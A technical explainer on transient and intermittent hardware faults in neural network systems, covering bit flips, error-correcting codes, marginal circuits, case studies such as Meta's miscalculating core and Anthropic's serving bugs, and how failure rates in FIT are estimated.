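# Transient and Intermittent Faults in Neural Network Systems: Causes, Frequency and the Reliability of Impact Estimates

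## What transient and intermittent faults are

A transient fault in a computer happens once, from a passing cause, and does not damage the hardware. The usual example is a particle from a cosmic-ray shower that turns a stored 0 into a 1. An intermittent fault recurs at irregular intervals because part of the system has a lasting weakness that shows only under certain conditions, such as a circuit that runs fast enough when the chip is cool but too slowly when it is hot. A permanent fault is present all the time until someone repairs or replaces the part.

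Machines that run neural networks can have any of these faults. Transient and intermittent faults are the hardest to notice because either can change a number and do nothing else. The program keeps running and uses the wrong number in the next calculation. Engineers call a wrong result that raises no error signal silent data corruption, or SDC. Published estimates of how often SDC happens and how much it harms a neural network differ a good deal, partly because of physics and method, and partly because people use the same words for different things.

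### The computation and its numbers

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its weights are numbers set during training, and a large language model has billions of them. In a forward pass, the computer feeds an input through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as a score for each of ten image classes or for each possible next word. Running a trained network this way is called inference.

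During training, the program also compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next round starts from the new weights.

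The effect of a wrong number depends on where in this loop it occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of hardware faults in language model training, contrasts a wrong activation, which the computer uses and then discards, with a wrong weight gradient, which changes the weights and so persists. During training, however, a wrong activation can also corrupt the gradients of its own round, because the backward pass reuses the activations. This doesn't happen during inference, where nothing computed for one input normally changes the weights for the next.

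Many networks store these numbers in bfloat16, a format of 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight bits (the exponent) set the order of magnitude, and seven bits (the mantissa) fill in the digits. For ordinary numbers the value is

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent read as a whole number from 1 to 254, and m is the mantissa read as a whole number from 0 to 127. An exponent of 255 stands for infinity or for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an undefined result. A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0, and one flipped bit can do very different things to it:

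| Bit that flips | Value in place of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit does even more damage to a weight of 1.5. It changes the stored exponent from 127 to 255, which turns the weight into NaN, and almost any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN.

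### From fault to failure

Most of the field starts from the vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is a departure from correct service that the user can observe. An error is a wrong value inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. Van de Goor illustrates the terms with a car in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on testing digital systems. The puncture in a tyre is the fault, the low pressure is the error, and the undrivable car is the failure.

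Suppose the weight of 0.5 is in an image classifier. A neutron strikes the silicon near the memory cell that holds the weight's highest exponent bit, and the charge released by the strike flips the cell. The strike is the fault, and it is over almost at once. The error is the value now stored in place of 0.5, which is 1.7 × 10^38. At first the error has no effect, and Avižienis and colleagues would call it latent, meaning present but undetected. The next forward pass reads the weight and multiplies an activation by it, which sends an enormous number through the remaining layers. If the classifier then tells the user that a dog is a bird, that wrong answer is the failure.

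A corrupted weight does not always make the network's output wrong. The activation it multiplies may be zero, so the product is still zero. The program may overwrite the memory cell with a fresh copy before anything reads it, or correct signals elsewhere in the network may outweigh the bad one. Avižienis and colleagues attribute such cases to redundancy, whether intended or accidental, and to the system's behaviour, since a program may never use the part of its state that is wrong.

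The chain can also repeat, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If a memory chip returns 1.7 × 10^38, the chip has failed, but the classifier built on it has so far only suffered a fault. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, the standards body for electrical engineering, describes a fault as resulting from a failure. This looks like the reverse order, but the two accounts are consistent once the boundary of the system is defined. For a neural network, the natural boundary is the output that a person or another program receives.

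Papers differ on what counts as a failure. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes a checkpointing system for language-model training, uses "error" for a fault that has reached the software and "failure" only for crashes and frozen systems, with silent corruption as a separate outcome. Under the 2004 definitions, a wrong answer that reaches the user is a failure even if nothing crashed. A failure rate based on the 2004 definitions therefore includes cases that one based on *PHOENIX*'s usage leaves out.

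### Four outcomes

Much of the evidence about faults in neural networks comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately corrupt values in a running or simulated system and observe the effects. For classifiers, *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions* (2024) sorts each trial by comparing it with a fault-free run. If the network's confidence in each class is identical, the fault was masked. If the confidences change but the predicted class does not, the trial is a safe, or tolerable, silent data corruption (SDC). If the predicted class changes, it is a critical SDC. The remaining trials end in a crash or a hang, usually because the program tried to access memory it was not allowed to use.

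The distinction between tolerable and critical corruption is specific to programs whose output is reduced to a decision. *CHAOS* (Vinciguerra, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a fault injector for simulated processors in general, sorts outcomes into crashes, detected but unrecoverable errors, silent data corruption (SDC), masked faults and timeouts. A single class for silent corruption suits a sorting program or an encryption routine, where any difference in the output is a mistake. For a classifier, it would group a shift in the third decimal of a confidence score with a dog labelled as a bird.

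This ambiguity affects two common measures. A component's vulnerability factor is the share of faults in it that reach the output. It will be larger if any change in the output counts than if only critical errors count, meaning errors that change the network's decision. Failure rates are given in FIT (failures in time), the expected number of failures per billion device-hours, and they also depend on what was counted as a failure.

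The four classes also fit some uses of neural networks better than others. A classifier gives one answer per input, so it is clear whether a fault changed the decision. With a language model, a fault may change how a sentence is phrased without making the text worse. Training has no single decision to compare, so researchers look at the loss or the quality of the finished model instead.

### What error-correcting codes cover

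Bits in computer memory flip often enough that designers build in protection. An error-correcting code (ECC) computes check bits from the data and stores them alongside it, so that the hardware can recompute them on reading and compare. Modern GPUs, the processors that do most neural network work, usually store 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, according to *RangeGuard* (2026), a proposal for protecting neural networks against memory errors.

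The comparison yields a 16-bit pattern called the syndrome, which has 65,536 possible values. All zeros means that the check found no error. In the most familiar scheme, 272 of the other values each correspond to one of the 272 bits in the block (256 of data and 16 of check), and the hardware flips that bit back. For most of the remaining values, the damage can't be repaired and the hardware reports an error. Such a code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. With three or more flipped bits, detection is likely but not guaranteed. The hardware detects about 99.6% of badly scrambled blocks. In the other 0.4% or so (272 divided by 65,536), the syndrome matches one of the 272 repairable patterns, so the hardware flips the wrong bit and passes on bad data.

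Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, call these codes ineffective against three or more flips in memory. The codes carry no guarantee against that many flips, but "ineffective" seems too pessimistic about how often they would fail. A more serious gap, which the paper also lists, is that ECC protects stored data but not against errors that arise during computation or on communication paths without their own protection.

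*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how ECC can miss such an error on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, can multiply 8-bit whole numbers and add the products into a 32-bit sum. If a particle strikes the adding circuitry, it flips one bit of the sum, which can change the result by as much as 2^31, or about two billion. The chip then writes the wrong sum to memory, where the ECC hardware computes check bits from that wrong value, so every later check passes. Memory with perfect ECC can therefore still hold wrong numbers, and a log of ECC events will not record them.

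### Recurrence and lasting weakness

A transient fault does not come back, and the system has no lasting weakness that would make it do so. An intermittent fault comes back because of a lasting weakness in the system, but the system works correctly between its appearances. A permanent fault never goes away.

van de Goor arrives at much the same division by way of causes. Transient faults come from the environment: cosmic rays, alpha particles (which trace radioactivity in a chip's packaging gives off), fluctuations in the power supply, static discharge. Engineers treat them as non-recurring and assume no damage. Intermittent faults come from the system itself, through loose connections, ageing components, signals that arrive only just in time, or electrical values that have drifted from their specification. Vinciguerra and colleagues give one example of each kind: a cosmic ray that flips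 a bit until the next write puts it right, a loose solder joint that corrupts data at certain temperatures or voltages, and a burnt-out transistor.

Wei, Rashid and colleagues, in *Comparing the Effects of Intermittent and Transient Hardware Faults on Programs*, draw a transient fault as a single blip on a timeline and an intermittent fault as bursts of activity separated by inactive periods. A burst starts when the activation condition is met, which is the combination of data, temperature, voltage, clock frequency or load under which the weakness shows. In the 2004 vocabulary, the fault is dormant between bursts. For example, a slow circuit path might give the right answer for nearly all pairs of numbers and miss its deadline only when a carry has to travel the full length of an adder on a hot day. The errors will look random to an operator who does not know the condition, although the physics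 behind them may be regular.

### Hard cases

A transient fault can cause a lasting error. If a particle flips a bit in a stored weight and nobody reloads the model for a month, every answer in that month comes from a corrupted network. The fault is transient, even though it looks permanent from outside, because the strike was brief and left the memory cell undamaged. Loading a fresh copy of the weights corrects the error completely.

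Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) reported a possible instance in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*. They put a small computer board in a proton beam while it classified images in blocks of 100 inputs, drawn from a pool of ten pictures, and reloaded the accelerator and the model between blocks. In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", though no picture in the pool showed a bird. The answers arrived at their normal pace, and the operating system's log and the power readings showed nothing unusual. A memory test also found no errors, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory and ran at the start of the block, before the wrong answers began. The wrong answers continued until the scheduled reload ended the observation.

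Memon and colleagues do not claim to know the physical cause, and the beam covered the memory chip and other circuitry as well as the processor. The case is good evidence that one disturbance can leave behind an error that outlasts it, but weaker evidence about where the error was. Memon and colleagues count events by their onset, so the 39 wrong answers make one event. Counting each wrong answer would give 39 from the same second of beam time, and could give millions on a server that keeps its model loaded for weeks. The experiment recorded only the winning class for each picture, so the results would not show corruption that left the winning class unchanged.

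An operator may detect one wrong calculation from a chip and scrap the chip the same day. If the chip had a marginal circuit, its fault was intermittent, even though it never recurred. Recurrence in the definition therefore has to mean that the fault would have recurred had the chip stayed in use. Conversely, two particle strikes on one healthy chip in a year are two transient faults, because the repetition is a coincidence. The definition is sound but hard to apply to records, because a log with a single error fits either kind of fault. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as the result of repeating the calculation on the same chip.

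A single defect can cause intermittent faults at first and permanent ones later, so its class describes the fault only at a given time. van de Goor reports a general assumption that components pass through a stage of intermittent faults as they wear out, and that these become permanent within hours, days or months. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving that draws on the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, similarly gives a component "on the verge of breaking down" as a typical source of intermittent faults. Tyagi and colleagues simulate both classes with one parameter, the share of training iterations in which the fault is active. A value of 1.0 makes the fault permanent and low values make it intermittent, with no defined threshold between the two.

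The last case involves no broken hardware. A programmer forgets to set a variable to zero at the start. On most runs the memory happens to hold zero already and the program works, but occasionally it holds something else and the result is wrong. By both questions this is an intermittent fault, because the weakness is lasting and the activation condition is whatever an earlier program left in memory. Avižienis and colleagues think most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are of this elusive kind. Unlike a marginal chip, the bug is present on every machine with a copy of the program. Moving the job to another machine may still make the symptom disappear for a while, and an operator can easily conclude that the first machine was bad.

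### The same words for different things

Engineers disagree on how to classify a marginal circuit that malfunctions under load. In a 2025 post on hardware reliability, Meta, the owner of Facebook, sorts the faults in its data centres into static, transient and silent. Its transient class includes load-dependent faults and devices that overheat, and Meta lists workload, temperature range, frequency and manufacturing parameters as contributing factors. Meta sets traps for the conditions under which such faults appear and marks the devices for mitigation or repair when a trap is triggered. Much of what Meta calls "transient" is intermittent in the sense defined here, since a one-off fault caused by a cosmic ray would not call for repair.

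The silent class overlaps with the others because it is defined by whether a fault leaves a trace, not by whether it recurs. Meta describes silent errors as often caused by silicon defects and dependent on data, voltage, frequency, temperature and age, which again resembles a description of intermittent faults. The same weak circuit could fall into either class, depending on whether it crashes a program or only produces a wrong result.

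Research papers don't classify faults consistently either. Tyagi and colleagues treat intermittent faults as permanent faults that appear only at some voltages and frequencies. Altenbernd and colleagues describe them as transient errors that can recur under certain conditions. Both papers were published in the same month and discuss defects in chips that train language models. *ITHICA* (2026), which proposes a way to catch silent corruption from defective chips, uses only two classes, permanent and transient, and counts manufacturing defects, wear-out and design bugs as permanent.

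*DRIFT* (2026) also uses "transient" broadly, but in a different way. It covers image generators running on chips whose operators have lowered the voltage or raised the clock speed to save energy or time, to the point where some signals arrive late and some results are wrong. *DRIFT* calls these errors transient, and the chip itself may be sound. But the errors will keep occurring as long as the settings stay the same, so "intermittent" is probably the better label. The lasting weakness is in the chosen voltage and clock speed, and changing them can fix it.

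Older usage is also inconsistent. Electropedia (2015) defines a *transient fault* as any fault that "disappears without intervention". According to a note in the entry, the previous edition, from 1990, called this concept an intermittent fault and gave "transient fault" as a synonym. Electropedia (2015) defines a *permanent fault* as one that remains until an intervention removes it. Avižienis and colleagues classify both transient physical faults and elusive faults as "intermittent". They advise that intermittent faults do not require isolating the faulty part, and that a recurring error indicates the fault is not intermittent. In present-day chip reliability, by contrast, recurrence identifies a fault as intermittent, and the normal response is to isolate the part.

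A count of transient faults from a company's fleet and a calculation of particle strikes may therefore cover different populations of faults, even if both are called transient. Before comparing such numbers, one has to check whether the faults came back and what the operators did with the machines.

### Keep the chip or remove it

The distinction determines whether an operator should keep a chip in service. A chip that a particle has hit is still as good as any other, so reloading the data and repeating the interrupted work is enough. Scrapping it would waste an expensive part, and its replacement would be just as likely to be hit. A marginal chip should come out of service, because its errors will return whenever the activation condition does.

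The standard remedy for an error in training is to restore the model's weights from a copy saved before the error and continue. This works after a transient fault. If the cause is a marginal chip that is still in the cluster, the restored run will eventually hit the same fault again. Meta notes that when faults spread NaN values through a training run, restarts eventually fail unless someone has found and removed the faulty machine.

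The distinction also affects how much a network's tolerance for noise can help. Because training already involves plenty of randomness, people often expect one bad number among billions of updates to have no lasting effect. Tyagi and colleagues accept this for occasional transient faults but doubt that it holds for recurring faults, where the same circuit corrupts the same kind of operation step after step.

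Particle strikes affect all chips of a given type roughly in proportion to their hours of operation, so an average rate per device-hour describes any one of them fairly well. Marginal circuits occur in only a small number of chips. Most chips will never produce an error from this cause and a few may produce thousands, so an average over the whole fleet describes almost none of them.

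## Causes: evidence from stress tests and case reports

### How a particle flips a bit

The particles that flip bits come from a chip's own packaging and from the sky. *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, a lecture by former IBM researcher Rauch, describes what happens when they hit a chip. Alpha particles, which consist of two protons and two neutrons, are the simpler case. Traces of uranium and thorium in the packaging's ceramic or solder emit them with energies of 4 to 10 million electronvolts (MeV), and they stop within 20 to 50 micrometres in silicon.

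As it travels, the particle knocks electrons loose, and each one leaves behind a positively charged gap called a hole. Most electrons and holes soon recombine, but near a transistor an electric field pulls them apart, and the moving charge makes a brief pulse of current. If a memory cell collects more than a certain amount of charge, called its critical charge, it flips and holds the wrong value until it is overwritten.

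Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so each MeV frees roughly 280,000 electrons, a charge of 44 femtocoulombs. A 5 MeV alpha particle releases about 220 femtocoulombs, or about 9 femtocoulombs per micrometre if its track is 25 micrometres long. According to *Proton and Neutron Induced SEU Cross Section Modeling and Simulation* (2024), the critical charge of memory cells is falling below one femtocoulomb, so a track through a fraction of a micrometre of sensitive silicon can be enough to flip a bit. Beta and gamma rays spread their charge too thinly to do this.

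Neutrons have no charge, so they can't free electrons directly. They are produced when cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. At sea level in New York, about 13 neutrons with more than 10 MeV cross each square centimetre every hour, and nearly all pass through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and breaks it up. In Rauch's example, the collision throws out two protons and two neutrons and leaves an unstable magnesium nucleus, which then splits into a neutron, three alpha particles and a carbon nucleus. The charged fragments free electrons just as an alpha particle from the packaging would.

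There is good evidence that both alpha particles and cosmic rays cause memory errors. In the late 1970s, an Intel memory chip began to fail at random, at a rate of 1% to 3% per 1,000 hours. In 1978, May and Woods, two Intel engineers, traced the errors to alpha particles from the chip's ceramic lid. The supplier's plant had been using water contaminated by uranium mine tailings. To study cosmic rays, O'Gorman of IBM compared error rates for a single type of memory chip at several altitudes and underground, and reported the results in 1994. Rock stops the neutrons from cosmic rays but not the alpha particles from inside the package, so the underground chips provided a baseline. Error rates differed widely between sites. However, radioactive polonium had contaminated these chips during manufacture, and the baseline fell as the polonium decayed.

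Gomi, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns*, put a memory chip behind particle detectors in a proton beam and had the chip check all its cells every 237 nanoseconds. In the reported run they recorded six bit flips and paired each with a proton. The match in time is weaker evidence than the match in position, because the researchers had to fit the offset between the two clocks and chose a value that paired all six. The flipped cell was on average 66 micrometres from the proton's measured position, on a chip about two millimetres across, and a simulation of the set-up gave consistent distances.

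One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells. Rauch puts the share of such events as high as 10% for one type of chip. Designers therefore keep the bits of each memory word physically apart, so that a single strike flips at most one bit per word, which the error-correcting code can repair. A strike may instead damage the device permanently or have no effect, according to *From MOSFETs to FinFETs*.

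### Signals that arrive too late

An intermittent fault usually needs no particle. Inside a processor, a clock ticks up to several billion times a second. At each tick, storage elements capture the signals at their inputs and send them on through the next set of logic gates, whose outputs have to settle before the following tick. If a signal is late, the storage element captures an old or half-finished value, and the next calculation uses it. The condition for a correct result is

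path delay + setup time ≤ clock period

where the setup time is the short interval before the tick during which the signal must already be steady.

A 2-gigahertz clock has a period of 500 picoseconds. If the slowest path takes 450 picoseconds and the setup time is 20, a sound chip has 30 picoseconds to spare. A badly formed contact that adds 20 picoseconds to the path causes no error by itself, and neither does a dip in supply voltage that adds 15. Together they raise the total to 505 picoseconds, and the signal arrives 5 picoseconds too late. The error occurs only when the data being processed cause a signal to travel along this path, and a slightly slower clock would hide the defect.

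Gil-Tomás, Gracia-Morán and colleagues (2012), in *Studying the effects of intermittent faults on a microcontroller*, list the physical weaknesses that can use up this margin or break a connection for a moment. Some of them are:

| Weakness | What changes in the chip | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing residue in a memory cell | A contact conducts only some of the time | A bit sticks at 0 or 1 for a while |
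| Electromigration (current slowly displaces metal) | Gaps form and the wire's resistance varies | Late signals, brief shorts or breaks |
| Soft breakdown of the gate oxide, a transistor's thin insulating layer | Leakage current fluctuates | Late or undefined signals |
| Ageing of transistors under heat and voltage | Transistors need a higher voltage to switch on | Late signals |
| Process variation (small differences from manufacturing) | Some transistors are slow from the start | Late signals |

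Gil-Tomás and colleagues compiled the list from the logs of real computers and from research on ageing. It is a good guide to which mechanisms are plausible, but it does not show how often each occurs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption* reports that root-cause analyses of silent data corruption often end at an open defect, a poorly formed connection. A large chip can have more than ten billion places where one could occur.

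Some of these weaknesses are present when the chip leaves the factory, and others develop later. Meta notes that a device may fail computational checks only after months of use, so a chip that passes its tests on delivery may still become faulty.

### Several causes at once

In the timing example, the bad contact caused an error only when a voltage dip coincided with data that used the slow path. Such triggers come and go for reasons unrelated to the underlying weakness, such as the weather, neighbouring jobs and the numbers in the calculation.

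How often such a fault shows depends on how often its triggers coincide, and this is easy to misjudge. Suppose that a weak path gives a wrong result only when the chip is hot, the voltage dips and the data use the full length of the path. Suppose also that the chip is hot during 10% of operations, the voltage dips during 1% and the data fit in 0.1%. These numbers are invented. If the triggers are independent, the chance of all three together is

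0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one operation in a million.

They may well not be independent. Heavy load heats a chip and also makes its supply voltage dip, and the job that causes the load may be the one with the awkward data. Suppose that a tenth of operations run under heavy load, and that each trigger is 11 times as likely then as at other times. The overall frequency of each trigger stays exactly as before:

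| | Heavy load (10% of operations) | Light load (90%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip is hot | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| Voltage dips | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Data fit | 0.55% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| All three together | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 60,000 |

At each of the two load levels, the example still multiplies the three chances. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two results, about 17 times the estimate that assumed independence. If heat and voltage depend on the load but the data do not, the factor falls to about 3. It can also fall below 1, because many processors slow their clocks when they get hot. This gives late signals more time, so heat and a missed tick would coincide less often than the product implies.

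More than 99% of the errors in this example fall in the busy tenth of operations, so they would come in bursts. A technician who took the machine out of service and tested it under light load would see, on average, one error in 8 million operations, while users had been getting one in 6,000.

### Stress tests on sound chips

In *An Experiment on Intermittent-Failure Mechanisms*, Cortes and McCluskey (1987) stressed sound chips with heat, abnormal supply voltages and extra electrical load until they behaved like marginal ones. They mainly tested a simple chip that counts from 0 to 15 in binary and then starts again. Its recommended limits were 4.75 to 5.25 volts and 70 °C.

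At 119 °C, counters from one of the four manufacturers worked correctly up to 5.48 volts. At that voltage they alternated between counting properly and bouncing between 14 and 13. At slightly higher voltages they bounced constantly. Above 5.57 volts they jumped from 14 to 5, and above 5.70 volts from 14 to 1. Every error started from 14, and Cortes and McCluskey saw none of the other wrong steps, such as from 10 to 9, that a fault striking at random moments would also have produced.

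Using the circuit diagram, they traced the errors to the circuit for the counter's lowest bit. In binary, 14 is 1110, so at that count this circuit has to hold its wire at 0 while it alone absorbs the current from all the gates it drives, which raises the voltage on the wire. Without heat stress, the wire was at 158 millivolts at count 14 and 113 millivolts at count 0, both safe levels. But between 25 and 125 °C, the leakage current through the chip's diodes rises about a thousandfold, which raises the voltage further. First one gate, then two, then three responded as if the 0 were a 1. The other manufacturers' counters had no gate with so heavy a load, and they worked at the same temperature and voltage. The errors therefore required a combination of this design weakness, heat, high voltage and a count of 14.

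A marginal circuit can also fail because the voltages that stand for 0 and 1 are too close together. Cortes and McCluskey caused this in another run by lowering the supply to between 2 and 3 volts at room temperature. They set the clock to 150 Hz, slow enough to rule out late signals, but all four makes of counter still miscounted. In three of them, the errors depended on the count.

At low voltage, one make of counter jumped from 12 to 15, an error that a standard test would have missed. Chip makers often design tests around stuck-at faults, in which a wire stays at 0 or stays at 1 whatever the circuit does. Cortes and McCluskey found a set of inputs that detects all single stuck-at faults in the logic that computes the next count. The set uses only eight of the sixteen counts, and 12 is not one of them, so a counter with this error could pass a test with 100% coverage of these faults and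 go back into service. They showed this by analysing the logic diagram and did not run the test on a failing chip, but the argument is simple enough that this hardly weakens it. They recommend testing each small part of the circuit with every combination of inputs, which would include 12.

Errors in single logic gates also depended on the input pattern. Cortes and McCluskey connected two XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, and put extra load on the wire between them. The first gate should output 0 when its inputs are both 0 or both 1. When the load pulled the wire towards the supply voltage, errors appeared only when both inputs were 1, because the gate pulls its output down less strongly in that case. With some other gates, signals switching elsewhere on the board triggered errors by making the supply voltage dip.

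Cortes and McCluskey explain this with a model from mechanical engineering, in which a part fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength. In a circuit, both stress and strength depend on the data as well as on heat, supply voltage and ageing. These triggers can partly replace one another, so a smaller voltage dip is enough to cause a failure on a hotter chip. The three-trigger example left this out because each trigger in it was either on or off.

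These results come from 1980s parts, some of them run far outside their rated limits, and probably apply only partly to modern processors. Most of the chips were of an older bipolar type. The study also included counters made in CMOS, the technology of nearly all processors today. These made no errors at 120 °C and 6.6 volts, and at low voltage they failed only because signals arrived late. The mechanism behind the error at 14 therefore probably doesn't occur in modern processors. The dependence on data probably still applies, because the data determine which path a signal takes, and CMOS gates under extra load also failed only for certain inputs. The study's main limitation is that every weakness it tested was artificial.

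*Intermittent faults and effects on reliability of integrated circuits* (Constantinescu, 2008) fills some of that gap with data from machines in use and with failure analysis, in which engineers examine a failed part to find the physical defect. Constantinescu, then at the chip maker AMD, found root causes that ranged from manufacturing residues to oxide breakdown. The errors came in bursts and at high rates, and changes in voltage, frequency and temperature could switch them on and off. This agrees well with the laboratory results, although nobody had introduced these defects deliberately. Constantinescu calls intermittent faults "a major source of errors" in modern chips and expects smaller and more complex circuits to have more of them.

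A remedy that works well for one wrong value a month can fail when a burst produces thousands in a second. Constantinescu argues that software-only remedies designed for particle strikes are too slow for a large burst, and that the hardware itself has to detect the error and retry the instruction.

### The core that miscalculated powers of 1.1

The best-known case of a marginal processor comes from Facebook (now Meta). *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit et al., 2021) describes a system that stored compressed files and decompressed them on request. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size and skipped it if the size was zero. The calculation occasionally returned zero for a file that was not empty, so the system never wrote that file to the output, and the software that queried the database eventually reported critical data loss.

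The job ran on many machines, and the error came and went. Engineers turned on detailed logging at every step and narrowed the problem to one machine, whose own system logs were clean. Even there the error was sporadic. Then they ran the job as a single thread, one sequence of instructions in place of many in parallel, and the error became consistent on core 59 of the processor, for certain numbers only. (Presumably the parallel version had been spreading its work over all the cores, so that only some of it landed on the bad one.)

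The size calculation raised 1.1 to a power and dropped the fraction. Core 59 gave these results:

| Calculation | Correct result | Result on core 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1^52 | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1^53 | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1^68 | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1^78 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| 1.1^107 | 26,854 | 32,809 |
| 1.1^3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1^−3 | 0 | 1 |

The calculations for 53, 68 and 78 gave the same answers in all three repetitions. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to trace a program in Scala, a high-level language, down to the processor's instructions. The first printout had 430,000 lines. They cut it to 60 lines that still reproduced the error and used this short test to find more machines with the problem.

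Dixit and colleagues correctly describe such faults as "reproducible and not transient". In the terms of the previous section, this fault was intermittent, because its activation depended on the core and the numbers. It wasn't permanent in the everyday sense, since core 59 calculated 1.1^52 correctly. With the same core and numbers, nothing about the fault was random. It had seemed random because the file sizes varied and, probably, because of how the work was scheduled.

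The case is strong evidence that a processor can miscalculate particular numbers while its logs show no errors, but weaker evidence about the cause. The investigation traced the fault to an instruction, and the defect behind it could have been a slow path, a bad contact or something else. The published runs also don't vary temperature or voltage, so one can't tell whether core 59 would have calculated 1.1^53 correctly at a lower temperature.

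### A software counterpart

Software faults can also be intermittent. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that three overlapping bugs made the company's Claude language models give worse answers to some users in August and early September of that year. One bug sent requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5, and a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Another bug, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

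The remaining bug, the one most like a marginal circuit, was in the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the TPU. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks from the most likely ones. The model computed these probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler made some steps run in a 32-bit format to save time. Different steps could then rank different tokens first. For instance, probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4008 differ in 32 bits but round to the same number in bfloat16. As a result, the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration.

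Anthropic had seen a symptom of this problem in December 2024 and put in a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). The symptoms also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

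Here too, a lasting defect showed up only under a particular combination of conditions. Users couldn't know the batch size, just as Facebook's engineers at first couldn't know which core had done the work. With all three bugs active at once, no single explanation fit the complaints. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that each bug produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Anthropic's regular evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic addressed the compiler bug by using the exact method, which had become fast enough.

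This is the company's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders can't check the percentages. But the technical explanation is specific enough to be credible, and some of it is unflattering to the company.

### Why cases do not give a frequency

A case report describes a failure that somebody noticed and explained, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. The report on core 59 would be the same whether one processor in a hundred had such a core or one in a million. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), written partly by Meta employees, states that there is no public data on how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results. Some figures exist for the number of defective chips, but they don't give this rate, because a defective chip may corrupt one program run in ten or one in a billion.

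Published cases probably also overstate how repeatable intermittent faults are. Facebook's engineers could diagnose their fault because core 59 gave the same wrong answer every time, once they had found the inputs that triggered it. They might have failed if the fault had also required high temperature and a voltage dip. Anthropic withdrew the suspect code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution without ever reproducing the compiler bug on that model. Faults with the most complicated triggers are the most likely to be recorded as one-off glitches.

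The 16% figure in the Anthropic case is the share of one model's requests that went to the wrong servers in one hour. It doesn't measure the share of answers that were wrong or how often such bugs occur. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, again traces a decline in quality to three separate changes. The two episodes show that such problems recur, but two episodes at one company are far too few to estimate a rate.

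## How failure rates are calculated and how complexity raises them

Because case reports can't supply a failure rate, engineers usually calculate one. They start from the rate at which physical faults occur and multiply it by the chance that a fault survives each stage on its way to a wrong decision:

critical errors per hour = N × λ × a × v × c ÷ 10^9

N is the number of devices, and λ is the raw fault rate of one device in FIT. The factor a is the chance that a fault is active. A fault from a particle strike is active if the strike hits a circuit in use, and a fault in a marginal circuit is active if its activation condition holds. The vulnerability factor, v, is the share of active faults that reach the output, and c is the share of faults reaching the output that change the network's decision.

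One FIT is one event per billion device-hours, so a device rated at 1,000 FIT has one event every million hours on average, or every 114 years. A group of ten thousand such devices averages one every 100 hours. Engineers like the unit because they can add the rates of separate parts to get the rate for the whole system, which they can't do with mean times between failures.

With invented numbers, the estimate looks like this:

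| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Raw rate per device (FIT) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that the fault is active | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Vulnerability factor | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the error is critical | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One critical error every | 25 years | 9 months | 9 days |

In the middle column, the devices together have 0.03 faults an hour, or one every 33 hours. Half of these faults are active, a tenth of those reach the output, and a tenth of those change the decision, so a critical error occurs about once every 6,700 hours. Three of the factors differ tenfold between the low and high columns, so the results differ a thousandfold.

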